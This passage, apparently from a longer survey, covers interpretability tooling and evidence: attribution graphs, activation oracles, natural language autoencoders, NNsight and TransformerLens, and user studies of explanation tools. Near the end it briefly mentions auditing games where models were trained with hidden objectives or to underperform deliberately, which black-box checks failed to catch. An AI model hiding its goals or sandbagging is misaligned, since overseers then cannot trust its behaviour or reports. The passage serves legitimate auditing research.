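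Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand.

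### Following 36 + 59 through the graph

One published graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". It runs from input to output as follows:

1. Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their rough sizes.
2. One path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Other paths combine the rough sizes and activate features for sums near 92.
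4. The two results together activate a feature for sums that end in 95, which raises the logit for "95".

Step 2 needs a feature for the particular pair 6 and 9 because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature's input adds one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be too. A feature that was active for every sum of 5 would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

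To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the path for rough size mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. This supports the separation of the two paths. Doubling the remaining digit does not explain the new last digit in both tests. It fits 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph could be used to predict which part of the answer would change, but not its new value.

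### How faithful the graphs are

An exact match in output doesn't show that the replacement model uses the original's mechanism. Network B could replace Network A on every non-negative input, and a graph of B would show one hidden value where A has three. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rely on interventions like the ones above. They found that the effects generally matched the direction in the graphs, with some exceptions.

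These interventions also keep the attention patterns frozen, so they can't test why the model attended to particular tokens. That is the graph's largest omission, although it does show what information moved between tokens. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected attention.

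Error nodes are a further weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study that scored feature circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they preserved under mean ablation. The circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean full preservation. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted features depended on information that nobody had interpreted. The study shows why a readable circuit can leave out most of the computation, although its score doesn't apply to Anthropic's graphs, which use a different kind of dictionary.

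Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which reads images as well as text. That version uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and human experts still derive the final circuit.

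### Asking a language model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. To use one, a researcher stores activations from the target model, then gives the oracle a question with a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the stored activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

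h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then outputs an answer in ordinary text. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the stored activation but not its size.

The training data had about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle predicted nearby tokens. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could find information that was absent from the text. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and collected activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly answered questions about facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

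These oracles must have extracted some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. Even a correct answer has the same limit as a probe's result, because the oracle reads h(x) without running g.

An activation oracle may answer correctly without using the activation's deeper content. According to Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, it may instead reconstruct the nearby words and answer from those, which they call text inversion, or use its own knowledge. In an experiment on politically censored topics, an oracle without activations answered as well as or better than one with them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) likewise found that descriptions often reflected the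 describing model's knowledge more than the target model's.

To control for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model logic and maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. They forced the model to produce the same words at the tested point whether or not the problem was complete. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, even though the activations came from both complete and incomplete problems. In another test, the oracle was supposed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems but kept returning "10" and "12", whatever the problem.

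Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) respond in *Building Better Activation Oracles* with better training data and activations from several layers. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also argue that poor results on detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) came mostly from oracles that answer "no" by default. One oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 on such a task but an AUC of 0.83. AUC measures how well the oracle's scores separate the two classes, and 0.5 is chance. The default "no" answers may not explain the whole dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC and got 0.55 to 0.60.

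The improved oracles still hallucinate often. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur. On a task about secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. The filter removes answers that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that the oracle repeats consistently.

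### Checking a description by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder adds a check that oracles lack. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both models to minimize the average squared error of the reconstruction. They report quality as

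fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error)/(error from always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Translating a description into French or paraphrasing it lowered this figure only slightly, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

A description can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The descriptions often made false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. These checks covered only claims about the input text,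 which the researchers could verify, so they can't directly establish whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

Editing the description of an activation can test whether the described content affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it shows that the described content could affect the rhyme.

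### Shared techniques and different answers

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring input features, training examples and model components differ mainly in what they score. The techniques are largely the same:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
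|---|---|---|---|
| Change one part | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

TracIn adds up gradient comparisons over the course of training. Datamodels predict a model's output based on which examples were in its training set, and COAR predicts the effect of ablating several components by adding up the components' scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit this scheme.

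Methods that share a technique can also share its weaknesses. Removing one of two duplicate training examples may change very little, just as occluding one input at (1, 1) changes nothing. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, has the same problem with saturation as gradient saliency. In Network B, the input to the ReLU is 1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (1, 1). Patching −1 into the (0, 0) run raises the output by 1, but the gradient estimate is a rise of 2. Patching 1 into the (1, 1) run lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 0. Averaging the slope between the two values, as integrated gradients does, gives the correct change in both cases. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that researchers in one area can borrow solutions from another.

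But the same formula can answer different questions. Consider a third network:

Network C: y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(2x1 − 1)

The table gives Shapley values at (1, 1) for all three networks, with baselines taken from the run at (0, 0).

| Network | Scores for x1, x2 | Scores for the hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, −1 |
| B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |

A and B have the same input scores but different component scores, and A and C have the same component scores but different input scores, so neither kind of score determines the other. Neither determines the scores for training examples, because different training sets can lead to the same weights.

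Zhang and colleagues describe input, component and data scores as complementary. They give the example of a model whose input scores show no reliance on a sensitive feature, although some of its neurons encode biased patterns. The choice of score also depends on what the user can change. Input scores are relevant to someone who can alter the input, component scores to someone who can edit the model, and data scores to someone who can retrain it.

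## How software separates the two levels

LIME has to run the model on many altered copies of an input, while a chart of how a layer's weights changed during training needs records of finished runs. explAIner, Spinner and colleagues' extension of TensorBoard, supports both with two separate servers behind one interface.

### Two requests in explAIner

explAIner adds four tabs to TensorBoard, for understanding a model, diagnosing faults, choosing refinements and writing reports. The diagnosis tab shows the model's graph next to a toolbox of explainers. A request for LIME goes through these steps:

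1. The user chooses LIME and picks a sample, such as an image of a digit.
2. explAIner sends the sample to a model server outside TensorBoard.
3. The server loads the trained model from a saved file and runs LIME on it.
4. The prediction and the explanation come back and appear together on a card.

A request for histograms takes a different route:

1. The user selects a node in the graph and chooses the histogram explainer.
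2. explAIner sends the identifiers of the node and the explainer to TensorBoard's own back end, which reads log files from training.
3. The back end returns summarized tensor data for that node.
4. The browser draws the histograms.

TensorBoard's back end can't handle the LIME request because it reads logs and doesn't run models. The logs hold values from training, which don't show what the model would output for a digit with one patch greyed out. TensorFlow also had no way to save a whole model in these logs, so Spinner and colleagues saved it separately and added a server to run it. The saved model can't replace the logs because it contains the weights from only one moment and can't show how they changed.

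Spinner and colleagues knew in advance which summaries their explainers would need, so they computed and stored only those summaries during training. This kept the logs about as small as ordinary TensorBoard logs, but it limits what developers can inspect afterward. For example, a histogram records how many weights fell into each range but not which weights they were, so a developer who wants to follow a single weight has to train again with different logging.

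The toolbox lists explainers from high abstraction to low. Spinner and colleagues don't give a reason for this order, but it fits their view that explainers treating the model as a black box are most useful to novices and people who apply models, while those that depend on the model's structure are most useful to developers. A user who works down the list also moves from questions about a whole prediction to questions about single nodes.

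explAIner gives some help in choosing a node. It highlights nodes to which the chosen explainer applies, and nodes that differ markedly from others of the same type. Neither kind of highlighting uses the result from LIME, so a user who learns that a prediction depended on the wrong pixels still has to guess which node to inspect.

The paper's main example stays at the high level, and no one inspects a tensor at any step. A network misclassifies a handwritten seven, and the user examines the image with saliency and LRP. Based on general rules about network design and earlier findings, explAIner then suggests adding convolutional layers. After the change, both heat maps highlight the relevant parts of the digit.

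Sharing data between tabs was one of the hardest parts of building explAIner. TensorBoard treats each tab as a plugin with its own data back end, and has no standard way for plugins to share results. Spinner and colleagues wanted a "provenance bar", a strip where the user can save and annotate findings from any tab, and had to add it to TensorBoard themselves. They also found that TensorBoard could analyse a model but not rebuild it, so explAIner recommends changes that the developer makes by hand in TensorFlow. They concluded that a system covering the whole process would need a more specialized architecture.

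### Logging, hooks and tracing

Logging in advance is one way to inspect tensors. It suits questions about training, but the developer has to choose which tensors to log before the run and can't change that choice afterwards.

A hook is a function that the software calls each time a chosen part of a live model runs, with that part's input or output as an argument. The function can store the tensor or return a different one. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the language model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer's MLP to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word such as "lie" rather than "truth".

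With ordinary hooks, the researcher writes the function, attaches it to the MLP, runs the model and removes the hook. If the researcher forgets to remove it, the three neurons stay at 10 in every later run. Each additional access point needs its own hook.

Deferred tracing separates the description of an experiment from its execution. The researcher writes the changes as ordinary-looking code inside a marked block. In the 2024 version of NNsight, Python doesn't carry out the tensor operations in this block immediately. It records them as a second computation graph, called the intervention graph, with two kinds of connection to the model's own graph:

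- A getter carries a tensor from the model into the researcher's code.
- A setter carries a tensor from the researcher's code back into the model.

When the block ends, the software joins the two graphs and runs them together. It returns only the tensors the researcher marked for saving. The joined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't write a value from layer 20 into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. They can store the value in one run and insert it in another, as in activation patching.

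Deferring execution makes debugging harder because the tensors have no values while the researcher writes the code block. NNsight can partly compensate by using placeholder tensors, which have a shape and data type but no values, to detect mismatched sizes before the real run.

| | Logging in advance | Hooks | Deferred tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user chooses tensors | Before training starts | Before each run | Before each run |
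| Can the user change tensors? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the user needs | Log files | A loaded model and code running beside it | A loaded model, which may be on a distant server |
| Can it show past training? | Yes | Only with saved copies of the model | Only with saved copies of the model |

The main advantage of the intervention graph is that a researcher can save it as a text file and send it to another computer that already has the model in memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides such computers for openly available models. Researchers need this because large models don't fit on ordinary hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model with 530 billion parameters that takes up a terabyte of GPU memory.

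The graph also makes it safer for researchers to share one copy of a model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. One person's code could interfere with another's, so every user needed a separate copy. NDIF runs many users' graphs on one loaded model without permanently changing it.

NNsight has since expanded beyond this basic design, and by June 2026 its documentation covered tracing inside a module's own code, lasting edits, skipping modules, and running on vLLM, a system for serving language models quickly. Tools differ greatly in speed when researchers collect many activations. The developers of a competing tool report in *vLLM-Lens* that their tool extracted activations 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version 0.6.3 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. They warn that they ran the test on the cluster for which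 they had optimized their tool, and that a newer NNsight version in development was roughly as fast as theirs on a single machine.

### The cost of storing tensors

Storage shows how different the products of the two levels are. Suppose a language model has 80 layers and represents each token by a list of 8,192 numbers after each layer. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so saving one list per layer requires

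8,192 × 2 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.31 MB per token.

An attribution method that explains one prediction produces one score per token, and each score takes up 2 bytes at the same precision as the saved activations. The saved activations take up 655,360 times as much space as the scores.

| Saved for each token | One token | A 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation list per layer | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB | 1.31 TB |
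| One attribution score | 2 bytes | 2 kB | 2 MB |

This still leaves out the values inside each layer. If the model has 64 attention heads per layer, its full attention patterns for the 1,000-token prompt contain 80 × 64 × 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, which take another 10.24 GB. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the size of the activation lists but quadruples that of the attention patterns.

Attribution scores take up more space when they explain a whole response, because each output token is a separate prediction. A 100-token response to a 1,000-token prompt needs at least 100,000 scores, but these take up only about 200 kB.

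High-level explainers tend to need more computation than low-level recording, even though their results are much smaller. One forward pass is enough to record every activation for a prompt. Attribution, a high-level method, typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, according to *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a library for explaining language models.

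Sending activations between computers also takes time. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' machines, and a researcher can change an activation by downloading it, editing it and sending it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF over a connection of about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the 1.31 GB in the table would take about 22 seconds to arrive. The two systems performed similarly when they only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. It made the change and calculated the logit difference on the server, then returned only that difference.

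Researchers can usually avoid storing everything by choosing a few layers and token positions, or by saving a summary, as explAIner does. Both require them to know beforehand what to look for. Someone who doesn't know where a fault is may have to store far more or repeat the run.

### Uniform names or the original model

Using the same code on several models is another problem, because developers give the same part different names. For example, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). These names come from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the most common source of code for open language models.

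Dumas describes a trade-off between two popular tools in 2025. TransformerLens used its own implementation of each model architecture, which gave corresponding parts the same names across models. But someone had to write each implementation, and it could produce slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight ran the original code, which preserved the model's exact behaviour but left the names different from model to model.

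TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports the mismatch for Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of several "expert" subnetworks. At 16-bit precision, the absolute error in its logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 0.2%. However, a tiny rounding difference can sometimes send a token to a different expert, and the two versions then carry out different calculations.

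Using a model's original code has risks too. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a single tensor instead of a tuple, a short list whose first item was that tensor. Existing research code often selected the first item. If the tensor holds a batch of prompts, that code now selects only the first prompt's activations. The code doesn't crash, so a researcher could average or patch the wrong numbers without noticing. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

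His own library, nnterp, keeps NNsight and the original models but gives the models' parts uniform names. When it loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1, and that changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the problem with version 4.54 on the day it appeared. They can't guarantee correct results, and access to attention probabilities still depends on variable names inside the Transformers library, which may change with any release.

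TransformerLens has since moved in the same direction. Version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of rewriting it. A small adapter for each architecture maps the model's parts onto uniform names. The new version supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the old rewritten models still work, but the next major version will remove them.

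This removes most of the trade-off that Dumas described, but each new architecture still needs an adapter, and version 3.0 was released without a settled way to spread a model over several GPUs. Larson's team checks each adapter by comparing its outputs with those of the original model.

Low-level work needs matching internal values as well as matching outputs, as another change in version 3.0 shows. The old TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading, which made the internal values easier to analyse but left the predicted probabilities the same. One adjustment subtracts the average logit from all the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets. But a researcher who reads the first logit gets 1 with the adjustment instead of 2.

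TransformerLens 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old adjustments, and its migration guide warns that analyses such as direct logit attribution may depend on them. A high-level explainer that uses only probabilities gives the same scores with or without them. Like Networks A and B, the two versions of the model agree on every prediction but differ in the tensors that a researcher reads. A published activation is therefore hard to interpret without the library's name, version and settings.

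### Interpreto and earlier toolkits

Interpreto keeps the two levels in separate modules. The attribution module scores tokens, words or sentences using any of ten methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients. The concept module uses NNsight to split a model at a chosen layer, collects activations from many texts and looks for recurring patterns in them. It can then use a language model to name each pattern, and it uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern contributes to the output.

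An attribution usually takes seconds. A small search for concepts takes minutes on a consumer graphics card, and training a large sparse autoencoder can take hours.

Poché and colleagues illustrate both modules with an imagined user debugging a model that recognizes emotions in text. KernelSHAP highlights plausible words, but several predictions are still wrong. The user turns to the concept module, which suggests that the model doesn't separate "fear" and "sadness" well. After further checks, the user finds that the same numeric label could mean different emotions in different data sources.

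The scenario shows that plausible highlights can mislead, because the model may respond to the right words and still give the wrong label. It gives weaker support for looking at activations. A table of correct labels against predicted ones would probably have exposed the confusion between two emotions using only the model's outputs. The actual error was in the data, and the user found it through further checks rather than by reading a tensor.

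The user in the scenario also has to transfer the finding from one module to the other. Interpreto can score how much each word or concept contributes to a prediction, but it can't yet score how much each word contributes to a concept, which would show what in the sentence activated "fear". Poché and colleagues plan to add this but not circuit analysis, so a user who wants to know how concepts in one layer produce those in the next needs another tool.

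*Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes an older library for image models whose three modules can exchange results. For example, a user can find a concept activation vector for stripes with one module, then pass it to the attribution module to see where in the image the concept appears. The third module generates an image that strongly activates the vector, which helps the user judge whether the vector represents stripes.

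Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, offers a broad set of attribution methods for classification and text generation. It doesn't search activations for unknown concepts, according to Poché and colleagues, so users who want both attribution and concept discovery have to combine it with another tool.

### Murano and the use of addresses

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed Murano to connect low-level operations. An experiment in Murano is a list of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations, choosing components, ablating them and measuring the effect. The steps share named results through a common store. Before running each step, Murano checks that the store contains the inputs that step needs.

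Components have standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. One step can rank the heads and save the addresses of the most important ones, and another can patch the heads at those addresses. The researcher doesn't have to translate names between libraries, where it's easy to make a mistake and test the wrong head.

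Path patching uses the part of an address that specifies a query, but all other operations reject it. Murano doesn't check that a step has produced the type of result it was supposed to, so a mistake may not appear until a later step tries to use the result.

The main evidence that Murano simplifies experiments is a count of statements in the core code. Patching each head of GPT-2 small in turn took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, and a study of truth directions took 10 in Murano and 14 in NNsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure ease of use. They didn't test how quickly users worked or how many mistakes users made.

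In a demonstration that combined the steps on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Murano passed six sentences containing "California" through a sparse autoencoder and ranked eight features by their activity on that word. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose feature 1466, the first whose three most promoted output tokens were all versions of "California", and added its direction to the model while the model answered four unrelated prompts. At a strength of 420, two answers contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four turned into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

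The software passed the feature from one step to the next without difficulty, but this is little evidence of what the feature normally does. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the feature may also respond to other things and that they didn't achieve coherent control of the topic. An address guarantees that two steps refer to the same component, whether or not that component matters.

Murano also does not provide high-level explanations. Its attribution step scores attention heads and MLPs, and none of the seven kinds of operation that its developers list scores the words of a prompt. Their comparison with other tools, based on documentation from August 2026, also leaves out scoring the words of a prompt. They found that TransformerLens directly supported recording, component attribution, patching and attention analysis, and that NNsight directly supported recording and patching.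 Users of both tools needed extra code or a companion package for the other operations.

In the same comparison, Neuronpedia, which runs in a web browser, supported recording, steering, sparse autoencoders and probes, but not patching. It also hosts attribution graphs, which link the tokens of a prompt to features inside the model. It is not in the table below because it is a platform for many methods rather than a single toolkit.

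| Tool | Scores parts of the input | Works with internal tensors | How a finding passes between levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| explAIner | Yes | Shows summaries from training | The user saves results side by side |
| Xplique | Yes | Finds concept directions | The attribution module can locate a concept in an image |
| Interpreto | Yes | Finds concepts in activations | The developers plan a link |
| Murano | No | Records and changes activations | Steps share addresses, but only for internal components |

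### Following one wrong digit

InTraVisTo, a visual tool for language models, helps users by letting them move between an output and its internal causes in one place. In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to reverse the number 13843234. The model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3.

InTraVisTo displays a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the word or digit that best matches the activation at that point, which the tool finds with a version of the logit lens. To reduce the errors that the ordinary logit lens makes in early layers, it blends two matrices:

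W = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out

Here l is the layer, L is the number of layers, W_in matches activations to the model's input tokens, and W_out is the usual unembedding matrix. The blend shifts from W_in at the bottom of the model to W_out at the top.

The grid showed that the model settled on the wrong digit about one layer later than on the right ones, and with lower probability. Brunello and colleagues then looked at each layer's parts separately. In the fourth-last layer, around layer 29, the MLP output matched "8", the correct digit. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit there but failed to carry it through to the final output.

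A second display estimates how much each part contributed to the final activation from the length of the vector it adds. It attributed 1.7% to this MLP and at least 1.8% to each of the other contributions at the same layer. That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, and even a long vector can have no effect on the answer if later layers don't use its direction.

Finally, Brunello and colleagues tested their idea by injecting "8" into the model's activations. InTraVisTo measures how far an activation h points towards one token's embedding and moves that amount to another's:

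h′ = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

Both embeddings have length 1. If h · e_old is 4, the tool subtracts 4 times the old embedding and adds 4 times the new one. With "8" injected, the model wrote 432348313. The first eight digits are now correct, but there is an extra 3 at the end.

This shows that changing an activation can correct the digit, but not that the model had computed the digit and lost it, because injecting "8" would probably make "8" more likely whatever caused the error. A better test would be to remove the MLP output that matched "8" and see whether the probability of "8" fell, or to strengthen it and see whether the answer changed. InTraVisTo let the user quickly form a specific suspicion about one part of one layer, instead of searching 32 layers by hand.

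### When to keep the levels apart

Separate tools have practical advantages. An explainer that needs only inputs and outputs works with any model that the user can query, including closed ones. NDIF, by contrast, can't offer access to the internals of proprietary models unless their developers take part. Such an explainer would also have kept working after the change in Transformers 4.54, because the model still gave the same outputs for the same prompts. Code that reads tensors needs updating whenever someone reorganizes the model's internals.

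The need for low-level access also limits which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. More capable open models were available by then, so they attribute part of the gap to engineering and hardware demands. If every explanation required loading the model's internals, users who only want to know which words mattered would face these demands too.

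Combining the two levels in one tool is worth the effort when a user has to repair a model or test a claim about its mechanism. With separate tools, the user has to check by hand that both results refer to the same thing. In explAIner, the saved model and the logs may come from different points in training. In Interpreto, attribution scores are for whole words by default, while activations in a text generator are for tokens, and a word may consist of several tokens.

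The baseline is the easiest detail to lose. In Network B at (1, 1), zero ablation of the hidden value does not change the output, although Shapley values computed from the baseline (0, 0) credit both inputs. Replacing the hidden value with its value at that baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, which agrees with the Shapley values. A user can run this second test only if the explainer has recorded its baseline.

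Tools can therefore stay separate and still support this kind of work if each explanation comes with the exact tokens, the baseline, the output it explains and the version of the model. Someone with only black-box access could produce the explanation and record these details, and a developer with the weights could use the record to start looking for the cause.

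## Whether access to internals helps people and AI auditors

Seeing a model's internals is useful only if it leads to correct conclusions about the model. Research with people offers little evidence on this because it has mostly been about tools that score the parts of an input, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Experiments with AI auditors can test this more directly, because researchers can give the same auditor different tools and run it thousands of times on models with faults they planted.

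### Nine sessions with explAIner

Spinner and colleagues tried out explAIner, their extension of TensorBoard, with nine people. In sessions of about an hour, a member of the research team worked with one participant at a time. The participants examined networks that read handwritten digits and said what they were thinking as they went. They came from three groups:

- Two novices, doctoral students in computer science who knew the basics of machine learning but had never built a neural network.
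- Two model users, doctoral students who analysed language data and had no experience with deep learning.
- Five developers who already knew TensorFlow and TensorBoard. Two worked in industry and three were students.

Before seeing the system, the developers had specific uses in mind, such as finding out how a feature influences a decision. The novices and model users named broader aims, such as building trust. During the sessions, developers valued the diagnosis tab, which contains the explainers, more than the other participants. They also wanted the graph to show details such as numeric parameters and code, though some said they wouldn't need a graph for a model they had built themselves. All nine participants liked being able to save their findings. Developers would use this to exchange results with colleagues, while novices and model users would use it to justify decisions.

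Some participants distrusted the explainers' output, which worried developers and novices more than model users. This distrust was reasonable, because some saliency methods produce nearly the same heat map for a trained network and a random one. Spinner and colleagues suggest explaining the explainers, for example with a heat map of LRP's relevance scores in every layer. This would show how LRP computed its scores, but not whether they are faithful to the model.

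Participants most often asked for a simpler graph, with the option of switching to the full one. They also asked for more low-level tools, and some wanted to apply high-level explainers to chosen layers, which would have connected the two levels, a link explAIner lacked.

Nine sessions can produce a useful list of requests, but they can't show that explAIner helps anyone diagnose a model. Spinner and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't count how many faults people found. With only two people in a group, one person's opinion makes up half of that group's result. Participants may also have held back criticism because a member of the team that built the tool worked beside them. The paper concludes that the system "leads to an informed machine learning process", which is more than this design can support.

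### Planted problems in a dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could find problems deliberately added to a dataset. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work, then built those problems into a 1994 census dataset. Models used this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Of eleven other data scientists, five used SHAP scores to explore a model made of many decision trees, and six explored a generalized additive model, which computes a separate function of each input and adds the results. A person can inspect the whole of a generalized additive model by plotting each function.

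| Problem | Participants who identified it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may not suit current incomes | 10 |
| Finding improvements from 20 misclassified people | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns that both record education | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The best result is weak evidence about the tools, because anyone can suspect that a model from 1994 is out of date. The missing ages are a better test. Kaur and colleagues had entered 38 as the age of a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Seven of the 11 participants missed the problem, even though the researchers asked them directly about age and income.

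Only one person noticed the duplicate employer names, so at least five of the six people with the fully visible model missed them. Seeing everything a model computes is therefore not enough to find a fault in it.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that they trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even when its explanations were deliberately nonsensical, although more experienced data scientists did this less. The study had no group without a tool, so it couldn't measure how much the tools helped. It also used tabular data and didn't test inspecting a neural network's activations.

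### Non-experts with low-level tools

PatchLens brings two low-level methods, the logit lens and activation patching, to people without a research background. It runs in a web browser and displays a grid with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the tokens the logit lens finds there. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

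Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used code to run the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of them found something potentially interesting in prompts they wrote themselves. One student gave the model pairs such as "actor: actress" and then "pilot:". The logit lens ranked "steward" highly before the last layer, but the model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

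The student was rightly unsure how to generalize from this, because one prompt is weak evidence about others. Several participants asked for a way to test whether the model used what the logit lens had shown them, so Lincroft and colleagues added activation patching.

Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool that shows how the parts of GPT-2 fit together. Of 61 non-experts, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. The final knowledge test was inconclusive, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence either that PatchLens is better or that the two tools are equally good. But 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The PatchLens group also reported lower mental demand.

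PatchLens therefore seems to encourage experiments, but there is no clear evidence that people learned more from them. The study also doesn't compare high-level and low-level tools for finding faults, because neither group had a fault to find. Other recent evidence is limited too. The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) relied on subjective ratings and short sessions.

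Auditing games test people more directly, by asking a team to find a behaviour that someone else has trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These games need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer, whereas researchers can rerun an AI auditor as often as they like.

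### Pando's hidden rules

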